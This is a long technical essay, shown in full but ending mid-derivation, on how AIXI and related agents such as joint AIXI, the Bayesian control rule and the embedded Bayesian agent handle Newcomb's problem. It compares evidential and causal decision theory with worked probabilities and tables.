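AIXI takes one box whenever l is above 0.001, whatever the value of p. For example, if it is 99.8% confident that the box is already empty and gives the remaining 0.2% to linked programs, its expected payoff is $2,000 from one-boxing and $1,000 from two-boxing. So the defenders only have to show that AIXI would give linked programs slightly more than one chance in a thousand.

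That sounds easy, but it is less so in terms of program length. A weight of 0.001 means odds of 1 to 999, and each extra bit halves a program's weight. Imagine a single program with as much weight as all the fixed programs together. If only one linked program survives, it can be at most log₂ 999, or about 9.96, bits longer than that. (If several survive, their weights add up, so each can be a little longer.)

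| Extra bits in the linked program | Its weight, l | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | $29,303 |
| 9 | 0.002 | $949 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | −$24 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | −$999 |

AIXI can take one box even if the predictor is imperfect. If a linked program fills the box to match the action with probability q, AIXI takes one box when l is above 0.001 / (2q − 1). This threshold is 0.00102 for a predictor that is right 99% of the time and 0.005 for one that is right 60% of the time. If AIXI gave all its weight to a linked program with q = 0.99, it would value one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, the same values that EDT gives. An AIXI with enough weight on linked programs therefore acts like an evidential agent, even though it never treats its action as evidence.

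The threshold is the small prize divided by the large one, so it is low when the prizes are this unequal. With $100,000 in the transparent box, it would be 0.1, and a linked program could be at most about three bits longer than the fixed ones taken together.

The prisoner's dilemma against a copy is harder still. A linked program makes the copy's move match AIXI's. Suppose linked programs have weight l and the fixed programs predict that the copy will confess with probability p. AIXI's expected prison term is then 5l + (1 − l)5p years if it confesses and l + (1 − l)(1 + 7p) years if it stays silent. It stays silent only if 4l is greater than (1 − l)(1 + 2p). So linked programs need more than 20% of the weight if the fixed programs predict silence, and more than about 43% if they predict a confession. In the second case, a linked program even half a bit longer than the fixed ones would have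 too little weight.

### What a link costs

Both sides are guessing at the number of extra bits. The defenders' best argument for a small number is that AIXI starts with no information about which object in the world is its body. Every program that fits its history must already contain code that connects the actions it reads to a robot arm, or to whatever else the actions move. A linked program also connects those actions to the prediction. AIXI has no built-in assumption that an action can move an arm but not a prediction, although the second connection seems strange to us.

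Critics answer that the second connection is a special case. The predictor predicts everyone else's choices by studying them, so a linked program needs an extra rule that makes the predictor's hand follow the input tape when the player is AIXI. The program also has to specify which of AIXI's many actions matters. If AIXI faces Newcomb's problem in cycles 5, 67 and 166, the program needs either a list of those cycles or a routine that recognizes the problem.

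The critics seem to me to be right about AIXI's first meeting with the predictor.

 Nothing AIXI has seen by then depends on the link, so a linked program is longer than its fixed counterpart without fitting the history any better. One defender guessed that the link would take less than a hundred bits. At a hundred bits, l is around 10⁻³⁰, and AIXI takes both boxes unless later experience favors the linked program by a factor of about 2⁹⁰. (Repeated play might supply evidence of that strength.)

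Some defenders try to avoid counting bits. Newcomb's problem stipulates that the agent knows the predictor is reliable. If AIXI knows this, they argue, then by definition it must give most of its weight to programs in which the contents match its choice, and if it doesn't, it hasn't yet seen enough evidence to be facing Newcomb's problem. But AIXI could know that the predictor will be right about the action it actually takes without knowing that the predictor would be right whichever action it took. A fixed program with an empty box meets the first condition if AIXI takes both boxes, but only a linked program meets the second. The description of a reliable predictor clearly supports the first condition. One-boxers and two-boxers have argued since 1969 about whether it also supports the second, so the defenders can't settle it by definition.

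### Prediction or backward causation

Critics also object that a linked program doesn't describe a prediction. A prediction comes before the thing predicted, but in a linked program the action determines the contents of the box. An AIXI that believed this would think the predictor was cheating or using magic, and in that case even a causal decision theorist would one-box.

Defenders reply with an argument from determinism. Suppose that the world is deterministic and that you went to the shop today. The state of the universe at the big bang, together with the laws of physics, already settled that you would go. If you had stayed at home under the same laws, that initial state would have to have been different. Someone who had examined this different state could have predicted that you would stay at home. The initial state would have caused both the prediction and your staying at home, so your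 action would not have had to cause the prediction backwards in time.

On this view, when AIXI runs a program on two different actions, it compares two worlds with different beginnings. In one, the robot that carries out AIXI's decisions was always going to take one box, and in the other it was always going to take both. A predictor who examines the beginning of each world predicts the robot's choice correctly in both. Supplying the action as input is a crude way to specify the difference between the worlds, but it lets AIXI avoid modeling itself.

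A chronological program can tie the prediction to the action even though it has to print the percepts for cycles 1 to 49 before it reads the action for cycle 50. After reading the action, the program can restart its simulated universe with the action written into the initial state, let the simulated predictor find it there, and print only the percept for cycle 50. The extra running time doesn't affect the program's weight in AIXI, which depends only on the program's length and output.

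Critics reasonably reply that if the action is part of the world's initial state, it will usually leave traces, and AIXI might see some of them before it acts. The definition of a chronological program rules that out, so the program needs extra code to reveal the action to the predictor while hiding it from AIXI until the right moment. Defenders say the puzzle itself requires the box to be opaque. But an opaque box hides only the money, not whatever the predictor looked at, and if the predictor simply reasoned about the AIXI equation, it used nothing that was hidden from AIXI.

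The disagreement about causation matters less than it seems to, because AIXI treats a program only as a function from actions to percepts, with a length. The AIXI equation doesn't distinguish between an action that caused the contents and an action that shares a common cause with them. If an explanation based on magic and one based on initial states lead to the same program, they are the same hypothesis and have the same weight. Calling linked programs magical is therefore an objection only if the magic takes more bits to write down.

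### Do AIXI's programs have inputs?

The defenders who take AIXI's programs to have no inputs don't need linked programs. On their reading, AIXI sorts the programs that fit its history by what they print next, actions included. Let P₁ be the weight of those that print one-boxing and a full box, P₂ two-boxing and an empty box, P₃ one-boxing and an empty box, and P₄ two-boxing and a full box. The values of the two actions would then be

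$$V(\text{one})=\frac{1{,}000{,}000\,P_1}{P_1+P_3}\qquad V(\text{two})=\frac{1{,}000\,P_2+1{,}001{,}000\,P_4}{P_2+P_4}$$

If AIXI has learned that the predictor is reliable, P₃ is much smaller than P₁ and P₄ is much smaller than P₂, so one-boxing is worth nearly $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth little more than $1,000. An ordinary simulation of the predictor and the player would be enough here, with no special link, because the program itself produces the action.

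This is a coherent agent, but it isn't AIXI. The mistake is understandable because Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, presents two similar formulas. Solomonoff's sums over programs p with U(p) = x*, which have no input. AIXI's sums over programs q with q(y₁:ₖ) = x₁:ₖ, where y stands for actions and x for percepts. A footnote explains that q(y) means U(q, y), so the universal machine receives both the program and the actions. Hutter also writes actions and percepts inside the same brackets, underlining only the percepts to show that only they have probabilities. To a reader who overlooks the underlining, the expression looks like a joint probability divided by a marginal one. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) states that an environment "is not a joint probability distribution on actions and percepts".

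The correction changes how AIXI treats a program that prints two-boxing and an empty box. Under Hutter's definition, AIXI also runs that program with one-boxing as the input, and the program has to print something or stop. Under the mistaken reading, the program does not affect the value of one-boxing.

### Programs that stop

The defenders can also appeal to programs that stop producing output. A program could simulate a predictor who predicts that AIXI will take one box and fills the opaque box, then check AIXI's action when it arrives. If AIXI takes both boxes, the program loops forever and prints nothing more. Such a stopping program doesn't need to make the box's contents depend on the action, and its predictor is correct in every future the program describes.

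How AIXI values such a program depends on how it treats missing probability. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die, since an agent that receives no further percept can take no further action. They prove that, for an agent that maximizes expected reward, a program that stops is equivalent to one that enters a permanent state with zero reward in every cycle. The zero is a side effect of summing rewards only over the percepts that arrive.

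Let s be the weight of programs in which the box is full and which stop if AIXI takes both boxes. Let the rest be fixed, and suppose for now that this choice is the last of AIXI's life. The terms for the fixed programs differ by $1,000 as usual, so

$$V(\text{one})-V(\text{two})=1{,}000{,}000\,s-1{,}000\,(1-s)$$

One-boxing wins when s is above 1/1001, or about 0.000999. This threshold is very slightly lower than the one for a linked program, because a two-boxer in a stopping program doesn't even get the $1,000. The length allowance is log₂ 1000, or about 9.97 bits.

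But a stopping program can just as well assume two-boxing. In that case the box is empty, the program stops if AIXI takes one box, and it favors two-boxing by $1,000. If AIXI has a long life ahead of it, this matters a great deal. Let F be the reward that AIXI expects after the choice if it survives, and let s′ be the weight of programs that assume two-boxing. The advantage of one-boxing becomes

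$$1{,}001{,}000\,s+(s-s')\,F-1{,}000$$

If s and s′ are equal, F drops out, and the two kinds of stopping program together have the same effect as a linked program. Otherwise, F can outweigh everything else. With a billion dollars of future reward at stake, a difference of one millionth between s and s′ is worth as much as the $1,000 in the transparent box. When F dominates, AIXI would choose mainly to avoid death, and what the predictor put in the box would hardly affect its choice.

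The case for stopping programs also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Hutter assumes that rewards are never negative. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are non-negative and seeks it if they are negative. Normally, subtracting the same amount from every reward makes no difference to what an agent chooses. Here is how it affects the advantage of one-boxing in each kind of program, again supposing that the choice is AIXI's last:

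| Program | Original rewards | Every reward reduced by $1,001,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Linked | $999,000 | $999,000 |
| Full box, stops on two-boxing | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 |
| Empty box, stops on one-boxing | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |

The stopping programs swap places, because death is now the best outcome available. Linked programs are unaffected, which makes them a much better basis for the defense. Missing probability can also be interpreted as ignorance instead of death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) relates AIXI's values to Choquet integrals, a way of averaging that still works when probabilities don't add up to one. If an agent used the ignorance interpretation and assumed the worst, it would give a stopped program the lowest reward on the scale, and moving the scale would no longer change its choice.

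Critics ask what could lead AIXI to prefer a program with a stopping rule to the same program without one. Defenders reply that the rule is short, since it only makes the program loop forever if the action differs from the prediction, and that a fixed amount of evidence can overcome the fixed number of bits it adds. This reply works for linked programs but not for stopping programs. Deleting the rule from any stopping program leaves a shorter program that prints the same percepts for as long as the original keeps printing. No history can therefore favor the original, and its weight relative to the shorter program can only stay the same or fall to zero.

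AIXI may well continue to treat two-boxing as fatal. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it follows goes to zero over time, but they also give an example in which its estimate of the chance of dying if it leaves that path stays high. An AIXI that starts with enough weight on programs that stop when it takes both boxes could take one box every time it meets the predictor, and never test whether two-boxing is fatal.

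## The case for treating actions as interventions

Most of AIXI's critics and defenders assume that it ought to take one box, though they disagree about whether it does. Causal decision theorists reject that assumption and hold that an AIXI that takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000 has done as well as it could in its situation. Some researchers who work on learning agents also think agents should treat actions as AIXI does, but their reason is that an agent that counts its own actions as evidence can form false beliefs.

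### Why two-boxers aren't rich

One-boxers ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), answers that two-boxers never had the chance to get rich. There was no million to take when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". If someone good at predicting people rewards irrationality, then irrational people will be rich, but their wealth is not evidence about how to choose.

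Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, stages the argument as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Their predictor is right 90% of the time. Erica says that a single game might come down to luck, so they should compare average winnings over many games. Chloe agrees, but insists that both players must face the same boxes. These are the average winnings per game:

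| | Taking one box | Taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes that one-boxers face (90% full) | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Boxes that two-boxers face (10% full) | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares the average payoffs, which are $900,000 for one-boxers and $101,000 for two-boxers. Chloe compares the two figures in each row, where two-boxing always pays $1,000 more.

Lewis wanted one-boxers to accept at least that a predictor can make rational people poor, whatever rationality turns out to be. He concluded, with regret, that they can consistently deny it, and he called the debate a standoff. Suppose the predictor announces that he will reward whichever choice is irrational according to EDT. Once an agent believes that a choice comes with the million, making that choice is good news, so EDT recommends it. The predictor has therefore promised to reward a choice that is both rational and irrational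 according to EDT, which is impossible.

Frank Arntzenius later proposed a case in which EDT agents do seem to lose money predictably. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. EDT prefers the Red Sox whichever you hear, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. EDT agents therefore always back the Red Sox and lose 70 cents a game on average, while CDT agents back the Yankees and gain 70 cents. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, object that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong population of acts.

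The second objection is about which choices count as the same choice. Wolfgang Schwarz says in a blog post, also titled *Why ain'cha rich?*, that Ahmed groups choices by what the agent knows when choosing. A bettor who knows she will win is then in a different situation from one who knows she will lose, and in each situation the Red Sox are the better bet. Schwarz, a two-boxer, groups choices by everything outside the agent's control, which in Newcomb's problem includes what is in the opaque box. One-boxers do better than two-boxers under Ahmed's grouping but worse under Schwarz's. Schwarz admits that he can't justify his grouping without begging the question, and says that Ahmed can't either.

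Two-boxers have another argument that doesn't depend on who ends up rich. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a case where the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless you pay, say, $100,000. An EDT agent who sees the contents will take both boxes whatever they are, so with a 99% accurate predictor she expects to earn only $11,000 if she looks. She expects $990,000 from taking one box without looking, so she pays. A CDT agent has no reason to pay to stay ignorant, since she would take both boxes anyway.

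The one-boxers' wealth matters more if the question is what kind of agent to build. Schwarz says everyone agrees that if you could choose your way of deciding before the prediction, you should choose to be a one-boxer. Someone designing a successor to AIXI is in that position. Schwarz's earlier post, *On Functional Decision Theory*, replies that the best design depends on the environment, since someone might just as well set out to punish agents for not following CDT. He would rather build a CDT agent and change its goals. If each prisoner in the prisoner's dilemma cared about her partner's sentence as much as her own, a CDT agent would stay silent, because silence would cut their combined sentence from ten years to eight if the partner confesses, and from eight to two if the partner stays silent. A designer could make the same change to AIXI's rewards without changing how it treats actions.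 Schwarz concedes that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but says that such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. That is less reassuring for software whose source code a predictor can read.

### Delusions from one's own actions

The argument from learning starts with an agent that imitates an expert. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), which Hutter and Legg co-wrote, describes two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A probabilistic model of the expert's behavior works well for prediction. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly implies that the prize is in box 1.

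Now let an agent use the model to choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so the model gives each box a probability of ½, and the agent picks box 1 at random. If it then conditions on its own action as it would on the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{prize in 1}\mid \text{open 1})=\frac{1\times\tfrac12}{1\times\tfrac12+0\times\tfrac12}=1$$

The agent is now certain it will find the prize, and it would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2. If it treats the action as an intervention, it drops the factor for how likely the expert was to open box 1, and its probability of finding the prize stays at ½.

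Opening the box would correct this particular delusion. In a second example, the evidence is noisy and the delusion can survive it. A slot machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An agent that imitates the expert starts with a credence of 1/5 that any given arm is best. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and loses. A loss is three times less likely if arm 3 is the best arm, so it should count against arm 3. But an expert is six times more likely to pull an arm if it is the best one. If the agent conditions on its own pull, the two factors combine to double the odds of arm 3 against each other arm. The table gives the credence that arm 3 is best after a run of losing pulls on it:

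| Losing pulls on arm 3 | Agent conditions on its pulls | Agent treats its pulls as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/13 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/37 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/109 |

Each loss on arm 3 makes the conditioning agent more confident that arm 3 is best. Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs for each kind of agent. Each run has twenty pulls, and arm 1 is the best arm. One conditioning agent pulled arm 3 nineteen times and won only five of its twenty pulls. Another settled on arm 2, and the third found arm 1. All three agents that treated their pulls as interventions ended up mostly pulling arm 1.

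### The Bayesian control rule

The remedy is older than these examples. In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, Ortega and Braun (2008) compare an agent to a statistician who fits a model to data and uses it to simulate more. She wouldn't add the simulated numbers to her data, because they only reflect what she already believed. But if the process she is studying responds to those numbers, she should learn from the response.

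Their Bayesian control rule applies this to agents. The agent has a set of possible worlds m, each with a policy suited to it, and a weight for each world. In every cycle it draws a world at random according to the weights and takes the action that the world's policy recommends. When the observation o arrives, it updates the weights:

$$P(m\mid \hat a_{1:t},o_{1:t})\;\propto\;P(o_t\mid m,a_{1:t},o_{1:t-1})\;P(m\mid \hat a_{1:t-1},o_{1:t-1})$$

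The hats mark actions treated as interventions. The formula has a factor for how well each world predicted the observation, but none for how well it predicted the action.

*A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) tests the rule by simulating an agent that might be in either of two worlds. In world 0, a suitable policy takes action 0 with probability 0.9, and the observation is 0 with probability 0.6. World 1 has the same probabilities with 0 and 1 swapped. Suppose the agent is in world 0 but happens to take action 1 first. If it conditions on that action, its credence in world 0 drops from 50% to 10%, and it would then need to observe six more 0s than 1s to consider world 0 more likely again. Meanwhile, its next action has an 82% chance of being another 1, which would mislead it further. In the simulations, the agent that followed the Bayesian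 control rule always settled on the right world, while the conditioning agent sometimes settled on the wrong one.

The Bayesian control rule can be very inefficient, as Ortega and Braun acknowledge. Suppose that an agent gets a reward only after taking the same action k times in a row, and doesn't know which of two actions it has to repeat. An agent that plans ahead tries one action k times and then knows which one is right. The Bayesian control rule draws a new world in every cycle, so until the first reward it chooses between the actions at random, and it needs about 2^k cycles to produce a long enough run, or about a million for k = 20.

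AIXI plans ahead, so it doesn't have this problem. But like the rule, it updates only on percepts, so it is immune to the delusion of treating its own actions as evidence about the environment. Ortega and colleagues say the same is true of reinforcement learning in general, which keeps the agent outside the model.

Treating actions as interventions doesn't guarantee that AIXI takes both boxes. Ortega and colleagues point out that the effect of an intervention depends on the causal order in the model. If the action came first and determined where the prize went, opening box 1 would make it certain that the prize was there, even if the action were treated as an intervention. AIXI's linked programs, which fill the opaque box to match the action, have this order. With enough weight on them, AIXI takes one box while treating every action as an intervention.

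### When an action is news

Ortega and Braun draw a strong conclusion from their work. Inference from one's own actions, they write, is "logically inconsistent and leads to paradoxes", and they cite Nozick's 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem. Their examples don't go that far. The agent with the prize and the frog goes wrong because it uses the expert's probabilities for its own random choice. The expert opens box 1 only if the prize is there, but the agent opens it half the time wherever the prize is. With the right probabilities, Bayes' rule gives

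$$P(\text{prize in 1}\mid \text{open 1})=\frac{\tfrac12\times\tfrac12}{\tfrac12\times\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12}=\frac12$$

Intervening gives the same answer. An agent can safely condition on its actions if it has an accurate model of how it chooses them.

For any two hypotheses s and s′ about the world, an agent with history h that conditions on its action a multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{P(a\mid h,s)}{P(a\mid h,s')}$$

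If the agent's choice depends only on its record, perhaps with some private randomness, this ratio is one and the agent learns nothing from its action. An action is informative only if it reflects something about the world that the agent's record leaves out. Human actions sometimes do this. For example, a driver who brakes before she knows why can infer that something is in the road, because her reflexes responded to information she wasn't yet aware of.

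Newcomb's problem can meet this test, because the predictor has examined how the agent makes decisions. An agent that doesn't know its own decision rule, or hasn't worked out what the rule recommends, learns about the rule by acting, and so learns about the prediction. With a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box multiplies the odds of a full box by 99. If the agent already knew its rule and had worked out the recommendation, it would learn nothing new from its action.

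AIXI's record contains its past actions and percepts but not the AIXI equation. Someone who knew the equation and had unlimited computing power could deduce AIXI's next action from its history, so seeing the action would give them no new information. AIXI can't make this deduction because its hypotheses don't explain its actions, so it misses a real connection between its action and what is in the box. An agent with a joint mixture, which predicts actions and percepts together, could take the connection into account, but it would also have to avoid the delusions.

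The argument from learning supports AIXI's treatment of actions in ordinary environments, where nothing outside the record influences both the action and the percepts, but not in Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theorists don't need the argument there, because they can agree that taking one box is evidence that the opaque box is full and still deny that this is a reason to take only one.

### The tickle defense

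Some evidential decision theorists have tried to show that a sophisticated EDT agent would take both boxes too. Suppose you feel a tickle in your little finger exactly when the predictor has filled the box. Once you have checked for the tickle, you learn nothing more about the box from your choice, so EDT recommends taking both. Likewise, if an agent already knows how fond she is of cats, she learns nothing more about the parasite by petting the kitten.

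Real predictors don't cause tickles, but Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that a rational agent can always use knowledge of her own beliefs and desires instead. Whatever the predictor detected can influence a rational choice only through those beliefs and desires, so an agent who knows them has the relevant information before she acts.

An agent might not be able to reason her way to this state. Let g be the probability that the box is full if she takes one box, minus the probability that it is full if she takes both. EDT values one-boxing at $1,000,000 × g − $1,000 more than two-boxing, so she prefers one-boxing as long as g is above 0.001. Brian Skyrms modeled an agent whose confidence that she will make a given choice grows while that choice looks better. Following Eells and Jeffrey, he assumed that g shrinks to zero as she becomes certain what she will do, whichever choice it is.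 An undecided agent starts with a large g and leans towards one box. As she grows more confident, g falls, and when it reaches 0.001 the two options are tied and her confidence stops growing. If g starts at 0.8 when she is evenly split and shrinks in proportion to the product of the two choices' probabilities, she stops when she is about 99.97% sure that she will take one box.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, asks why she should stop thinking there. Her choice is still correlated with the contents of the box, so she may have more to learn about herself. In his model, g keeps shrinking for as long as she deliberates, even when the options are tied. If each round of reflection halves it from 0.8, then g is 0.0016 after nine rounds and she still prefers one box. After ten rounds it is 0.0008 and she prefers both. From then on she grows more confident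 that she will take both boxes, until she is certain of it. In the simplest version of the model, she ends up believing that the box is equally likely to be full or empty, whichever choice she makes. Two-boxing is then worth $1,000 more to her than one-boxing, as it is to a CDT agent.

The model shows that EDT can lead to two-boxing if reflection removes the correlation, but it assumes that reflection does this. Huttegger grants that it may not, for example if you believe that the predictor knows more about how you make decisions than you do. Very little extra knowledge is enough, since even after full reflection EDT recommends one box if you think the predictor is more than 50.05% likely to be right whichever choice you make. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* identifies another gap in the defense. Self-knowledge may tell you what you will choose, but you could still slip when carrying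 out the choice, and if a slip is correlated with what is in the box, the act remains informative.

Lewis accepted that the tickle defense works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he thought decision theory should also advise people who know themselves less well. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* he adds that anyone still deliberating must lack some self-knowledge, or she would already know what she would do. Huttegger answers that we should compare the two theories at their best, as guides for agents able to follow them. He also thinks something is wrong with an agent whose act remains informative after full reflection. She believes that something other than her beliefs, desires and standards of choice influences what she does, so she doesn't regard herself as acting with what he calls integrity.

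That description fits some people, but even a program that chooses purely on the basis of its beliefs and goals may be unable to predict its own output before it finishes running. A predictor with a faster computer can run a copy of the program and find out first. The tickle defense doesn't apply to this program until it has finished deliberating. The defense doesn't justify AIXI's treatment of actions either, because it relies on the agent knowing its own beliefs and desires, and AIXI's hypotheses contain no information about AIXI's beliefs or desires.

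## The case for predicting one's own actions together with percepts

AIXI can't treat its choice as evidence about a predictor, because none of its hypotheses assigns a probability to that choice. One remedy is to use hypotheses that predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts, which Solomonoff's original mixture can supply. Its programs take no input and print a single sequence, which can be a history of alternating actions and percepts. One such program might describe a room containing a predictor, two boxes and a robot, and print what the robot does and sees.

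AIXI does not predict its own actions together with its percepts, though some of its defenders thought it did. Wyeth and Hutter have since defined an agent that predicts both, which they consider the most direct way to make AIXI part of the world it models.

### How an action shifts the weights

Let λ be a hypothesis about whole histories. Meulemans and colleagues call such a hypothesis a universe, since it covers both the agent and its surroundings. After a history h, λ assigns probability λ(a | h) to the agent's next action a, and probability λ(e | ha) to the percept e that follows.

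If λ has weight w(λ | h), then the probability that λ is true and the agent takes action a is w(λ | h) × λ(a | h). Adding this up over all hypotheses gives the mixture's own probability for the action, ρ(a | h). By Bayes' rule, the new weight of λ is its share of that total:

$$w(\lambda\mid h\,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)},\qquad \rho(a\mid h)=\sum_{\lambda}w(\lambda\mid h)\,\lambda(a\mid h)$$

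When the agent acts, a hypothesis λ gains weight if it gave the action a higher probability than the mixture ρ did. When the percept arrives, the agent multiplies the hypothesis's weight by λ(e | ha) / ρ(e | ha), much as AIXI does. So in each cycle, an agent with a joint mixture updates on both its action and the percept, while AIXI updates only on the percept.

The agent can use the action update before it acts. To evaluate an action, it works out what the weights would be if it took that action, and uses those weights to predict the percept:

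$$\rho(e\mid h\,a)=\sum_{\lambda}w(\lambda\mid h\,a)\,\lambda(e\mid h\,a)$$

This is the EDT formula, with hypotheses in place of hidden states.

Consider four hypotheses about Newcomb's problem. In each, the agent is disposed to take either one box or both, and the opaque box is either full or empty. An agent acts on its disposition 90% of the time. The predictor detects the disposition with 99% accuracy, and the agent doesn't know its own disposition, so the prior puts most of its weight on the two hypotheses in which the box matches the disposition:

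| Disposition and box | Prior weight | Weight after taking one box | Weight after taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.495 | 0.891 | 0.099 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Both boxes, full | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0.099 | 0.891 |
| **Chance that the box is full** | **0.5** | **0.892** | **0.108** |

The mixture gives each action a probability of 0.5. Taking one box therefore multiplies the weight of the "one box" hypotheses by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and the weight of the others by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. One-boxing is worth $892,000 and two-boxing $109,000, so the agent takes one box. None of the four hypotheses needs a rule that fills the box to match the action.

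An action shifts the weights only if the hypotheses give it different probabilities. An agent that is already sure of its disposition learns nothing about the box from its own action, as in the tickle defense. But an agent that is 99% confident that it is disposed to take one box still values one-boxing about $80,000 more than two-boxing. An agent takes both boxes only if it is more than about 99.99% sure of its disposition, whether that is to take one box or both.

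### Joint AIXI and the embedded Bayesian agent

Wyeth and Hutter call their agent joint AIXI. They start from Solomonoff's mixture over whole histories, ξ_U, and extract an environment from it by multiplying the conditional probabilities of the percepts:

$$\xi^{U}(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\xi_U(e_i\mid h_{<i}\,a_i)$$

Joint AIXI is the agent whose policy is optimal in this environment. It plans as AIXI does, except that it has a separate set of weights for each action. It uses its predictions about its own actions only to work out what each action would be evidence for, and ignores how likely it is to take each action when it chooses.

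Joint AIXI conditions on the action it is considering now, but not on the actions it intends to take later. Wyeth and Hutter call this somewhat short-sighted. An alternative definition in Hutter's 2005 book on universal artificial intelligence can be read as an attempt to condition on intended future actions too. But Wyeth and Hutter report, from unpublished work, that this alternative is not a chronological semimeasure.

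The embedded Bayesian agent of Meulemans and colleagues uses the same two updates but allows any countable set of universes and any prior over them. They call ρ(a | h) the agent's self-model and ρ(e | ha) its environment model. In each cycle, the agent computes the best policy under its environment model, acts on it, observes a percept, and updates on both the action and the percept.

An agent can extract an environment model from a joint mixture over actions and percepts by either conditioning on the action or intervening on it. Conditioning has two advantages. It allows agents to cooperate in situations where causal reasoners can't, and it fits current foundation models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions.

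Neither the case for cooperation nor the fit with foundation models would persuade a committed two-boxer. The first is a version of the argument that one-boxing is rational because one-boxers end up richer. The second is a reason to study agents that condition on their own actions, since people are building systems like them, but such systems can mistake their own actions for an expert's.

Meulemans and colleagues give a more intuitive description of their agent. If every universe is deterministic, taking an action rules out every universe in which the agent does something else. A version of the agent that plans one step ahead picks the action whose remaining universes have the highest average reward, so it acts as if it were choosing which universe to live in. AIXI's defenders similarly argued that running a linked program on two actions compares two worlds with different beginnings, but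 for Meulemans and colleagues' agent, the hypotheses themselves describe the different worlds.

Meulemans and colleagues point out that for any agent that predicts its own actions, one can build another that behaves identically without predicting them, by making it certain of a single environment, ρ(e | ha). In the four-hypothesis example, that environment fills the box with probability 0.892 if the agent takes one box and 0.108 if it takes both, which makes it a linked program with a noisy predictor. Meulemans and colleagues object that this translation hides an important difference, because the original agent is unsure which universe it is in and the new one is certain about its environment. The difference affects behavior if the agent uses its uncertainty to explore, for example by drawing a hypothesis at random and acting on it.

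### Updating on percepts alone

A joint mixture doesn't commit an agent to evidential reasoning. If the agent intervenes on its action instead of conditioning on it, the factor λ(a | h) drops out, and the weights stay where they were:

$$\rho(e\mid h,do(a))=\sum_{\lambda}w(\lambda\mid h)\,\lambda(e\mid h\,a)$$

If it has treated all its past actions this way too, then the weight of λ depends only on how well λ predicted the percepts:

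$$w(\lambda\mid h)\;\propto\;w(\lambda)\prod_{i<t}\lambda(e_i\mid h_{<i}\,a_i)$$

This is AIXI's rule, with the percept-predicting half of each universe serving as an environment, and the agent reasons as CDT recommends. In the example, all four weights stay at their prior values whichever action the agent considers, so the chance of a full box is 0.5 either way. One-boxing is then worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. The agent has the correct model of the predictor but takes both boxes because it doesn't use part of that model.

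Wyeth and Hutter apply this treatment to Solomonoff's mixture. They turn each joint hypothesis into an environment and mix these environments with fixed prior weights, which only percepts then update. The new mixture gives any sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives it. The same is true relative to the environment that joint AIXI uses, which is one of the components because Solomonoff's mixture is itself one of the hypotheses that it mixes. An agent using the new mixture therefore takes seriously the possibility that percepts depend on its actions in the way an evidential reasoner expects, but it tests that possibility as a causal reasoner would, by whether the predicted percepts arrive. Wyeth and Hutter say the agent seems to give some weight to both decision theories while judging them by the standards of CDT.

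### Why self-prediction is not enough

An agent can predict its own actions, update on them, and still take both boxes. Wyeth and Hutter show this with what they call the dualistic mixture. Each hypothesis in it pairs a policy π, which generates the actions, with an environment ν, which generates the percepts. The prior weight of a pair is the product of a weight for the policy, ω(π), and a weight for the environment, w(ν). Each of these is 2 to the power of minus the length of the shortest program for it. The probability of a history is

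$$\xi_{\text{dual}}(h_{1:t})=\sum_{\pi}\sum_{\nu}\omega(\pi)\,w(\nu)\prod_{i\le t}\pi(a_i\mid h_{<i})\prod_{i\le t}\nu(e_i\mid h_{<i}\,a_i)$$

The terms with π don't involve ν, and the terms with ν don't involve π, so the double sum splits into two factors:

$$\xi_{\text{dual}}(h_{1:t})=\Big[\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi)\prod_{i\le t}\pi(a_i\mid h_{<i})\Big]\Big[\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\prod_{i\le t}\nu(e_i\mid h_{<i}\,a_i)\Big]$$

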